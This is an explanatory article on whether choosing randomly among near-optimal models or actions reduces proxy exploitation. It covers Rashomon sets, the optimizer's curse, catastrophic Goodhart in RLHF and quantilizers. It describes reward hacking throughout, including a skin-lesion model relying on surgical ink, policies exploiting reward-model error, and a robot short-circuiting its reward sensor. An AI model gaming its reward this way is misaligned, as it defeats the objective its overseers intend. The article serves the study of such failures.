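# Does choosing randomly among near-optimal solutions reduce proxy exploitation?

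## Near-optimal sets, proxies and ways of choosing at random

In machine learning, and in much of statistics and administration, people choose among candidate solutions by a measurable score. The score is a *proxy* for the *true objective*, which is what they actually want but is usually too slow, costly or vague to measure directly. For instance, a hospital that wants a model to recognise skin cancer will pick one by its accuracy on a set of labelled photographs. *Proxy exploitation* means scoring well in ways that do not serve the true objective. Researchers call this reward hacking when the proxy is a learning agent's reward signal.

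The usual rule, *argmax selection*, is to take the candidate with the highest score. Often many candidates score almost as well as the best, and an alternative is to draw one at random from the whole group, best included, with equal chances. A solution that exploits a flaw in the measure may rank first because of that flaw, in which case a random draw will mostly miss it. But the solutions just below the top one may be worse than it in ways the score doesn't measure. Whether the draw helps or hurts depends on what the group contains and how likely the draw is to pick each member.

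### The near-optimal set

Let $R(h)$ be the *risk* of a solution $h$, meaning its average error or loss on the data that people use for scoring, so that a low risk is a high proxy score. Let $h^*$ be the solution with the lowest risk in the class $\mathcal{H}$ under consideration. The *near-optimal set* is then

$$S_\varepsilon = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : R(h) \le R(h^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The *tolerance* $\varepsilon$ is how far below the best score a solution can fall and still count as near-optimal. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

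The set's other name, *Rashomon set*, goes back to Breiman (2001), who borrowed it from Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Breiman's example was a regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of them give a fit within 1% of the best. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the set formally. It measures the tolerance from a reference model, which need not be the best one and could be a flowchart already in use in an emergency room. It also distinguishes the set defined by expected loss in the population from the set defined by loss in the sample, since only the second can be inspected.

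*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) argues for a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better later. One can estimate the necessary width from confidence intervals. This accounts for chance error in the score, but not for a score that measures the wrong thing, and no comparable rule for proxy exploitation follows from the definition.

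Algorithms can list the whole set for some simple model classes, such as sparse decision trees. Nobody can do this for neural networks, so researchers train a pool of models and keep those within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the pool, which gives them an *empirical* near-optimal set. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), the most common way to fill the pool is to retrain from different random initial weights. The pool may misrepresent the full set, and Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this point in *Allocation Multiplicity* to dispute several benefits that others hope to get from these sets.

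The source of the randomness matters too. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying one source at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Varying the initial weights often produced near-optimal sets that were smaller than those from the other two sources, but whose members disagreed more. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how differently they behave.

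### Predictive multiplicity and underspecification

Marx and colleagues use the term *predictive multiplicity* for when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for individual cases. They measure its *ambiguity*, the share of cases for which at least one near-optimal model contradicts the baseline model, and its *discrepancy*, the largest share of predictions that switching to a single near-optimal model would change. In the COMPAS data, American criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best model but contradicted it for over 17% of people. The choice among near-optimal models affected the predictions for 44% of people.

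In binary classification, this disagreement has an upper bound. Whenever two models differ on a case, one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they differ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. When $h^*$ is the baseline, the discrepancy is therefore at most $2R(h^*) + \varepsilon$. For example, if the best model has 5% error and the tolerance is 1%, a near-optimal model can disagree with it on at most 11% of cases. But the bound applies only to the data that produced the scores. On other inputs, two near-optimal models may disagree completely, and proxy exploitation often involves those inputs.

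D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this condition *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equivalent scores on held-out data from the training source. This is a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. Some may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. Ordinary test data will not expose the shortcut, so detecting it requires a *stress test*, such as comparing accuracy across subgroups, taking photographs with a different camera, or altering an input in a way that should not change the answer.

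### Structural failures and ties

D'Amour and colleagues discuss a network trained on photographs of skin lesions that came to rely heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so a model that uses the ink can be more accurate on these data than any model that uses only the skin. There will be no ink in deployment, where the model is supposed to inform the doctor's judgement. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure, in which the solution that exploits the proxy scores strictly higher than any solution that does not.

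Let $g$ be the gap in risk between the best exploiting solution and the best honest one. If the tolerance is smaller than $g$, the near-optimal set contains no honest solutions, so no method of drawing from it can return one. A random draw can therefore help with a structural failure only if the tolerance is at least $g$, and people who have no way to recognise honest solutions do not know how large $g$ is.

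In many other problems, the relevant features are enough to recover the label, so a model could reach the top score using them alone. Other models reach the same score by a shortcut, and the training data contain too little information to separate the two kinds, so they tie. Marx and colleagues give a small example of a tie. They place 100 points in four groups of 25 at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. Four different linear classifiers each get three corners right and one wrong. All four are exactly optimal, so they tie even at zero tolerance, but any two of them disagree on half of the points.

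When candidates tie exactly, argmax selection is already an arbitrary draw, decided by something such as the random seed, the order of the experiments or a rounding difference. Replacing it with a deliberate draw changes only the probabilities. The two situations should also produce different patterns of defects across models. If the cause is structural, identically trained models should share the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues instead expected defects to vary from one model to the next, and retrained models with new seeds to look for that variation.

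### The exploit share

The comparison between the two rules comes down to one quantity. Let $Q$ be the *sampling distribution*, the probabilities with which the draw picks each solution. The *exploit share* is

$$s(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{h \sim Q}\left[\, h \text{ exploits the proxy} \;\middle|\; h \in S_\varepsilon \,\right].$$

A random draw exploits the proxy with probability $s(\varepsilon)$. Argmax selection exploits it if the top scorer does, and otherwise not.

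Suppose there are 1,000 near-optimal candidates, and random selection gives each the same chance. If the 30 highest scorers are exploits and the rest are not, argmax selection always picks an exploit, while random selection picks one 3% of the time. If instead 900 of the candidates are exploits but the top scorer is not, argmax selection succeeds and random selection fails 90% of the time. The scores can be the same in both cases.

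Someone who does not know which situation they face can still compare the rules. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything they know, that the top scorer is an exploit, and suppose for simplicity that they know $s$. The draw is safer when $s$ is smaller than $p$. If exploits are scattered through the ranking at random, $p$ equals $s$ and randomizing gains nothing. Randomizing therefore helps only if exploits are more common at the very top than in the rest of the near-optimal set, and it is not enough for them to be rare. The draw also gives up as much as $\varepsilon$ of the proxy score, and among solutions that are not exploits, a better score may well reflect real quality.

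Widening the tolerance never shrinks the near-optimal set, but it can raise or lower the exploit share. The table continues the two examples, with the added assumption that the 100 honest candidates in the second have the 100 highest scores.

| Candidates within the tolerance | Exploit share if 30 exploits rank first | Exploit share if 100 honest candidates rank first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
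| 100 | 30% | 0% |
| 200 | 15% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 90% |

In the first example, a random draw with a narrow tolerance is no better than argmax selection. In the second, a narrow tolerance is harmless, but widening the set beyond the first hundred candidates makes the result steadily worse. A tolerance chosen for statistical reasons, or because 1% is a round number, may therefore help, hurt or make no difference.

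### What "at random" can mean

The effect of giving each candidate an equal chance depends on what counts as a candidate, so the rule is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose the candidates are *functions*, complete tables that give an output for every input. A uniform draw from all the functions that fit the training labels then predicts unseen cases no better than a coin flip, because for every function that gets an unseen case right, there is another that gets it wrong and is otherwise identical.

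A uniform draw over a network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, gives quite different results, because vast numbers of weight settings produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examined a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, for which there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. From the shape of the resulting curve, they estimated that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. The likely functions were all simple, meaning that each has a short description. This bias favours honest solutions only if the honest rule is simpler than the shortcut. The shortcut may well be simpler, since "look for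 ink" is a short description.

With decision trees, by contrast, giving every tree an equal chance can favour complicated rules. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) point out in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* that several trees can divide the data identically, and that the more complicated the division, the more trees produce it.

For a random draw over weights, the exploit share is the volume of weight space that holds near-optimal exploits divided by the volume that holds all near-optimal solutions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates volumes of this general kind for networks whose weights can only be plus or minus one. Volume in these networks is a count, so the paper estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

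In practice, people almost always retrain with a new *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, rather than draw random weights until some fit. The probability of each solution then depends on how many starting points lead to it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the resulting distribution of solutions with a *Bayesian posterior*, which reweights prior probabilities by how well each function fits the data. In their set-up, drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training set perfectly would give this posterior. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, counted how often each pattern of test predictions appeared, and found that the two distributions agree to first order. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as the batch size and optimizer.

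That agreement is impressive across probabilities that range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it is too coarse to determine an exploit share. A discrepancy of one order of magnitude can turn a share of 3% into one above 20%. In the first example above, if retraining reached each of the 30 exploits a hundred times as often as each honest candidate, the same near-optimal set would have an exploit share of about 76%. A shortcut that training finds easily would have this effect.

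Posteriors outside this special case have no sharp cut-off either. They give mediocre models some weight, in proportion to prior probability and fit, so the weight declines gradually and there is no tolerance to set.

The remaining kind of draw starts from a *reference policy*, a trusted or initial distribution over actions or outputs, such as the actions human operators usually take. The proxy is used only to narrow this distribution. A quantilizer, for example, samples from the top fraction of the reference distribution as ranked by the proxy. The exploit share then depends on how often the reference policy produces exploits and how much the proxy narrows the distribution.

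### One draw, many draws and averages

After choosing a distribution over models, one can draw a single model and keep it, or draw a new one for every case. Much of the theory on random models concerns the second option, called the *Gibbs classifier*, which can give different answers for the same input, as *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) notes. In *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) object that a patient needs one reproducible diagnosis, and they derive guarantees for a single model drawn once and then deployed. These guarantees bound the model's error on new cases from the same source as the training data, so they do not protect against a shortcut that works throughout that source.

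With an exploit share of 3%, a single draw and fresh draws for each case give the same expected number of exploiting decisions. A single draw has a 97% chance of producing a system that never exploits the proxy and a 3% chance of producing one that exploits it wherever it can. With fresh draws, the chance of at least one exploiting decision rises to 95% over 100 independent cases. A single draw is therefore much better if one bad decision would be catastrophic. Fresh draws may be preferable if the harm builds up slowly and someone is watching, since no one case or person bears all of it.

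Averaging is not a random choice, though people often mention the two together. An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several models, for example by majority vote, and Breiman recommended combining models this way as one possible fix for the multiplicity of good models. The vote is wrong on a case only if models holding at least half the total weight are wrong on it, so it errs at most twice as often as a random draw does on average. But if, on each case, slightly more than half of the models are right, the vote is always right, while a random draw is right only slightly more than half the time.

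By the same arithmetic, an ensemble can do worse than a single random draw. Suppose that the exploiting models all fail together on the cases that matter and the others all succeed. If 30 of the 1,000 candidates are exploits, an equal vote never fails on those cases, while a random draw fails 3% of the time. If 900 are exploits, the vote always fails, while a random draw still has a 10% chance of being right.

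## Theory: noisy scores and the cost of picking the top one

A score can mislead even when no candidate exploits a flaw in it. Suppose that each score is the candidate's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The candidate with the highest score probably got there partly through quality and partly through a lucky error, so on average its score overstates its true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is also called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. The effect also occurs when someone trains a model with many seeds and keeps the one with the highest score, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) finds it in the choice among language model outputs.

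To prove this, let $\mu_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$, $\phi_i$ its score, $T$ the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate with the highest true value. By definition, $\phi_T \ge \phi_b$ and $\mu_b \ge \mu_T$. On average $\phi_b$ equals $\mu_b$, so the top score is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the candidate that received it.

With three equally good candidates and normally distributed errors, the top score overstates the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 candidates, the average is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The overstatement shrinks when the candidates' true values differ. The table's figures, for three candidates with evenly spaced true values, come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their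 paper. A simulation error had made the original figures too low (for example, 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a gap of one).

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average overstatement | Chance that the top scorer is really the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The winner's score is most overstated when the candidates are equally good, and in that case the choice makes no difference. At a gap of one, the winner's score is still well above its true value, but argmax selection picks the best candidate 73% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a random pick. So the curse is a reason to distrust the winning score, but it doesn't yet justify picking a different candidate.

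Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior expectation, which pulls high scores down, and then take the candidate with the highest corrected score, with no random choice. The correction doesn't change the ranking if all the scores are equally reliable and every candidate has the same prior, but it can when reliability varies. For example, if true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 3 with error variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with error variance 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second candidate is the better choice.

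### How randomness limits the overstatement

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the overstatement for any selection rule, random or not. Their $\mu_i$ is the average score that candidate $i$ would get over many fresh datasets. They assume that each error $\phi_i - \mu_i$ is $\sigma$-*sub-Gaussian*, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

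$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\,\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

Here $I(T;\phi)$ is the *mutual information* between the choice and the whole list of scores, which measures how much the scores determine the choice. It equals $H(T) - H(T \mid \phi)$, where the *entropy* $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the choice before seeing the scores and $H(T \mid \phi)$ is the uncertainty after.

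The proof conditions on candidate $i$ winning, which changes the distribution of $\phi_i$. The mutual information $I(T;\phi)$ is at least the average KL divergence of the new distribution from the original, taken over winners. For a sub-Gaussian score, shifting the mean by $b_i$ requires a KL divergence of at least $b_i^2/2\sigma^2$. The average of $b_i^2$ over winners is therefore at most $2\sigma^2 I(T;\phi)$, and taking the square root gives the bound.

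Argmax selection leaves no uncertainty about which solution is chosen once the scores are known, so $H(T \mid \phi)$ is zero. A random draw leaves some, which lowers the mutual information. The errors then have less influence on which solution is chosen, so the chosen solution's error is closer to a typical error. If the choice ignores the scores completely, the mutual information and the bias are both zero.

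Russo and Zou analyze the most relevant case here, a uniform pick from the $m_0$ highest of $m$ scores. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and identically distributed, the bound on the expected overstatement falls from $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ for argmax selection to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/m_0)}$. With 100 candidates and $\sigma = 1$, drawing from the top ten lowers the bound from 3.0 to 2.1. If the errors are normal, the actual expected overstatement is 2.5 for argmax and 1.7 for the top-ten draw.

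### The exponential mechanism

A draw from the top ten treats the first and tenth candidates alike and never picks the eleventh. The *exponential mechanism*, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 for releasing results from private data, has no such cut-off. It picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e$ raised to a multiple of its score. Brown and He (2026), in *Exponential Mechanism and Inverse Sensitivity*, write it in this form, with $\eta$ here for the privacy parameter that they call $\varepsilon$:

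$$\Pr(T = i) = \frac{e^{\eta\phi_i/2\Delta}}{\sum_j e^{\eta\phi_j/2\Delta}}.$$

The *sensitivity* $\Delta$ is the most that changing one record in the data can change any score. For accuracy on $n$ test cases, it is $1/n$. A large $\eta$ makes the rule nearly the same as argmax selection, and $\eta = 0$ gives every candidate the same chance. Rogers and Steinke (2021) explain in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* that adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and taking the highest result gives exactly the same probabilities. They also state that the expected score is at most $(2\Delta/\eta)\log m$ below the best.

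The rule is *$\eta$-differentially private*, which means that changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\eta$. This holds because the change moves each score by at most $\Delta$, which changes the numerator and denominator of that probability by a factor of at most $e^{\eta/2}$ each. No single test case can influence the choice much, so the choice can't depend heavily on the chance features of one test set.

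*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) derives a guarantee about overfitting from this. For accuracy on $n$ independent test cases, the probability that the chosen model's measured accuracy exceeds its accuracy in the population by $\eta$ or more is at most $3e^{-\eta^2 n}$. With 100,000 cases, 100 models and $\eta = 0.01$, the probability of overstating accuracy by one percentage point or more is below 1 in 7,000. The chosen model's measured accuracy is then, on average, at most 0.9 points below that of the top-scoring model.

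Argmax selection has a stronger guarantee if the 100 models are fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. Textbook bounds then limit the same probability to about 1 in 5 million, without sacrificing any accuracy. The exponential mechanism is useful when people reuse the data *adaptively*, so that the models they try next depend on earlier results and there is no fixed list to count. The privacy parameters of successive selections then add up. Ten selections with $\eta = 0.001$ are together 0.01-private and have the guarantee above, but each may now lose nine points of accuracy instead of 0.9. Dwork and colleagues also give a composition rule under which the total grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of selections, but with a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails.

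Both this guarantee and Russo and Zou's bound concern the gap between a score on one dataset and the same score on fresh data from the same source. Like the guarantees for a single model drawn once, they don't protect against a shortcut that works throughout that source, such as surgical ink.

### Less overstatement, worse choice

Even when random error is the only problem, reducing the overstatement can make the choice worse. Take 100 candidates whose true values $V$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The proxy score is $U = V + X$, where the error $X$ is another independent standard normal draw. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, and $U$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the top score averages about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the score, so on average half of any score is real:

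$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u/2.$$

| Rule | Expected proxy score | Expected true value | Expected overstatement | Chance of a candidate worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax selection | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1% |
| Random pick from the top ten | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Random pick from all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Picking at random from the top ten cuts the overstatement by about a third and the true value by the same amount. Picking from all 100 removes the overstatement, but the scores then play no part in the choice. Halving the winner's score corrects the overstatement without giving up the winner.

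Russo and Zou saw the same trade-off in a simulation of the exponential mechanism. They mixed 1,000 candidates with a positive true value with 100,000 whose true value was zero, and selected 100. The random rule always overstated the value of the selected candidates less than taking the 100 highest scores did. When the positive value was very small, both rules mostly chose worthless candidates, and when it was large, both chose almost exclusively good ones. In between, where the choice of rule affects accuracy most, the random rule chose fewer good candidates.

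In general, whether a random draw can beat argmax selection depends on $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u]$, the expected true value at each proxy score. Suppose the scores are the only information that distinguishes the candidates. If the expected true value never falls as $u$ rises, no rule for drawing from the ranking can beat argmax selection on average, however noisy the scores are. A draw does better only if the expected true value falls somewhere near the top, and by enough that its average over the candidates in the draw exceeds that of the top-scoring candidate. The earlier requirement that exploits be more common at the very top than in the rest of the near-optimal set is the special case in which exploits are worthless and all other candidates are equally good.

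A single exploit reverses the result of the normal example. Suppose one of the 100 candidates is replaced with one that always scores 5 and is worth 0. One of the other 99 candidates scores above 5 only about 2% of the time, so argmax selection now has an expected true value of only 0.05. A random pick from the top ten hits the exploit one time in ten and has an expected true value of 1.1. But ten such exploits fill nearly the whole top ten, and the random pick then does no better than argmax selection. Drawing from the top twenty instead gives an expected true value of 0.6.

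### Heavy-tailed error

The curve can also turn down without any deliberate exploit, if very large errors are much more common than very large true values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what such errors do to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the method that trains a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to human preferences. The training usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy, in order to stop the model from drifting far enough to exploit weaknesses of the reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The objective is

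$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. When this has an optimum, the optimum is a close relative of the exponential mechanism: it multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ is infinite and no optimum exists.

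Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Their construction moves a total probability of $c/t$ onto outputs that score above $t$, which raises the average score by about $c$ or more. For example, suppose the reference scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. With $c = 10$ and $t$ equal to a million, the policy scores above a million about once in 100,000 outputs, its average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, the same rise would require a KL divergence of about 10, however large $t$ is. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can gain almost no true value, so nearly all of the extra score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops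 being a good one once it becomes a target.

This part of the theory does not assume that error and true value are independent. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy score and KL divergence both grow during training, which could leave room for real improvement. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

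Two further theorems drop the penalty and condition on a proxy score above a threshold $t$. Kwa and colleagues note that this could describe an agent that takes random acceptable actions, so it models drawing from a near-optimal set. Both assume that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to the reference average as $t$ rises. A random draw from above a very high threshold is then worth no more than a draw that ignores the proxy. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as $t$ rises.

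At moderate thresholds, the heavy-tailed case is one where randomizing helps. Keep the true values standard normal, but let the error follow Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$. Because $V$ is standard normal,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = -\frac{f'(u)}{f(u)} \approx \frac{4}{u} \quad \text{for large } u,$$

where $f$ is the density of $U$. A score of 10 therefore indicates a true value of about 0.4, and a score of 100 indicates 0.04. Among 10,000 candidates, the top scorer has an expected true value of about 0.16, while a random pick from the top 100 has one of about 0.6.

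Choosing randomly from a near-optimal set would miss this gain if the set is defined in the usual way, as the options scoring within a small tolerance of the best. In the example, the top score is typically about 25 and the runner-up a fifth lower, so a set with a tolerance of 3% of the top score would contain only the top scorer about nine times in ten. Getting the gain requires including options with scores as low as about 5, so the set has to be defined by rank or by a threshold well below the best score.

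Capping the proxy can have the same effect, since all candidates above the cap tie and argmax selection becomes an arbitrary draw among them. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that it can introduce other errors. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to make a very large gain larger or a very large loss smaller.

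To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones on tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas heavy tails would allow larger gains with much less divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tail of the reward is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

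In practice, independence is the assumption less likely to hold. Kwa and colleagues consider it violated, and suspect that this is why strong optimization can lower true value even with light-tailed rewards. They construct an example with standard normal true values in which the error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, yet the expected true value stays bounded as the threshold rises. Its limit is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the highest scores come mostly from candidates with $V$ just below 1. Before approaching that limit, the expected true value falls from about 0.87 at a proxy score of 2 to 0.29 at a score of 4. A draw that includes candidates near 2 can therefore have a higher expected true value than a top scorer near 4.

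## Theory: guarantees from sampling the top of a trusted distribution

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top of a ranking, however far those options score below the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarizes the results. The rule needs a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the frequencies with which people take each action, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It has three steps:

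1. Rank all actions by their proxy score $U$.
2. Starting from the top, collect actions until their combined probability under $\pi_0$ reaches $q$.
3. Draw one of the collected actions, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_0$.

If the last action takes the total probability past $q$, only the part needed to reach $q$ counts. Suppose four actions, from best score to worst, have reference probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. With $q = 0.1$, the first contributes five percentage points and the second five of its 15, so the quantilizer picks each of them half the time. With $q = 1$, it reproduces the reference policy. As $q$ approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action among those the reference policy sometimes takes.

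### The cap on each action

The draw divides the reference probability of each collected action by $q$. The last action may get less than that, and the rest get nothing. So for every action $a$, the quantilizer's probability $Q_q(a)$ satisfies

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost that the proxy leaves out, such as the harm from a market crash that a trading program might cause. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

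$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that the cost is never negative, so the bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly or why.

If the cost is 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else, the inequality limits the exploit share. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's actions is an exploit and $q$ is 0.01. The exploit share is then at most $0.0001/0.01$, or 1%, which it reaches if every exploit ranks in the top hundredth. The earlier examples assumed an exploit share, but here the limit follows from how rarely a trusted policy exploits the proxy.

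### Why the rule has to be random

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. If a rule gives some action more than $1/q$ times its reference probability, and that action is the only costly one, then the rule's expected cost is more than $1/q$ times that of the reference distribution. A rule that meets the guarantee for every possible cost must therefore cap each action at $1/q$ times its reference probability. The highest-scoring rule under this cap gives as much probability as allowed to the action with the best proxy score, then to the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

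Always taking the action at the 99th percentile avoids the extremes but puts all the probability on one action. If that action has a reference probability of one in a million and carries all the hidden harm, the expected harm is a million times that of the reference policy. A random draw spreads the probability out, so the expected harm stays within the cap however the harm is distributed across actions.

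Another option is to discard the top hundredth and sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The cap is then $1/0.09$, or about 11, slightly worse than the 10 from sampling the whole top tenth, and the average score is lower. This is better only if exploits cluster in the top hundredth. Someone with reliable estimates of expected true value could just take the option with the highest estimate, but the case for quantilizing is that such estimates are often missing.

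### When the guarantee is the best available

A proxy can also underrate actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the proxy $U(a)$ plus a *hidden reward* $I(a)$, which is negative where the proxy overrates an action and positive where it underrates one. The reference policy consists of human demonstrations. Carey assumes that their average hidden reward is at least $-k$, on the grounds that good teachers will show in their behavior anything they leave out of the stated objective. A rule's guarantee is its expected performance under the worst hidden reward that fits this assumption.

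Suppose first that the hidden reward never exceeds some limit $c \ge 0$. Then $c - I$ is a non-negative cost, and its reference average is at most $c + k$. The cap keeps its average under the quantilizer to at most $(c+k)/q$, which rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

Taylor had proved this for $c = 0$, where the proxy can overrate actions but never underrate them. With a suitable $q$, no other rule has a better guarantee. A rule that sometimes takes an action absent from the demonstrations has no guarantee, because the assumption places no limit on the loss from that action.

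The result changes if losses are at most $c$ but gains have no limit. Imitating the demonstrations then guarantees $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] - k$, and taking the top-scoring action guarantees $\max U - c$. No rule can guarantee more than the larger of these. (The theorem as printed gives the smaller, but Carey's proof supports only the larger.) Quantilizing with $q$ below 1 fails here because the reference policy may reach its acceptable average by combining losses of $c$ on most actions with very large gains on a few. A quantilizer that drops those few actions keeps only the losses, and if a rule risks losing $c$ anyway, taking the top-scoring action guarantees at least as much.

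If the hidden reward can be arbitrarily high or low, only exact imitation of the reference policy has a performance guarantee. Any other rule takes some action more often than the reference policy does and another less often. If the first action brings a large loss and the second brings a gain that offsets it in the reference policy's average, the rule's average still falls, and it falls without limit as the loss and gain grow.

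For a numerical comparison, let $k = 2$. Suppose the reference policy has an average proxy score of 10, and the top tenth of its distribution averages 50. The best action scores 100, but the reference policy chooses it with a probability of one in a million. The table gives the guaranteed performance.

| Limits on the hidden reward | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Top-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|
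| At most 0, no lower limit | 8 | 30 | −1,999,900 |
| At least −30, no upper limit | 8 | 20 | 70 |
| At least −150, no upper limit | 8 | −100 | −50 |
| No limits | 8 | None | None |

An upper limit of zero is plausible for a narrow task, such as a game in which the designer wants a high score but objects to one trick. *When to use quantilization*, an online discussion of these theorems, considers the case without limits a better fit for general, autonomous tasks, because an action's distant consequences could be extremely good or bad. MIRI reports the related problem that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer may then keep much of the reference policy's hidden harm and lose the hidden benefits that offset it.

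### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a guarantee without a trusted policy by assuming that few situations are misleading and many are good. The agent moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A state is *corrupt* if the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

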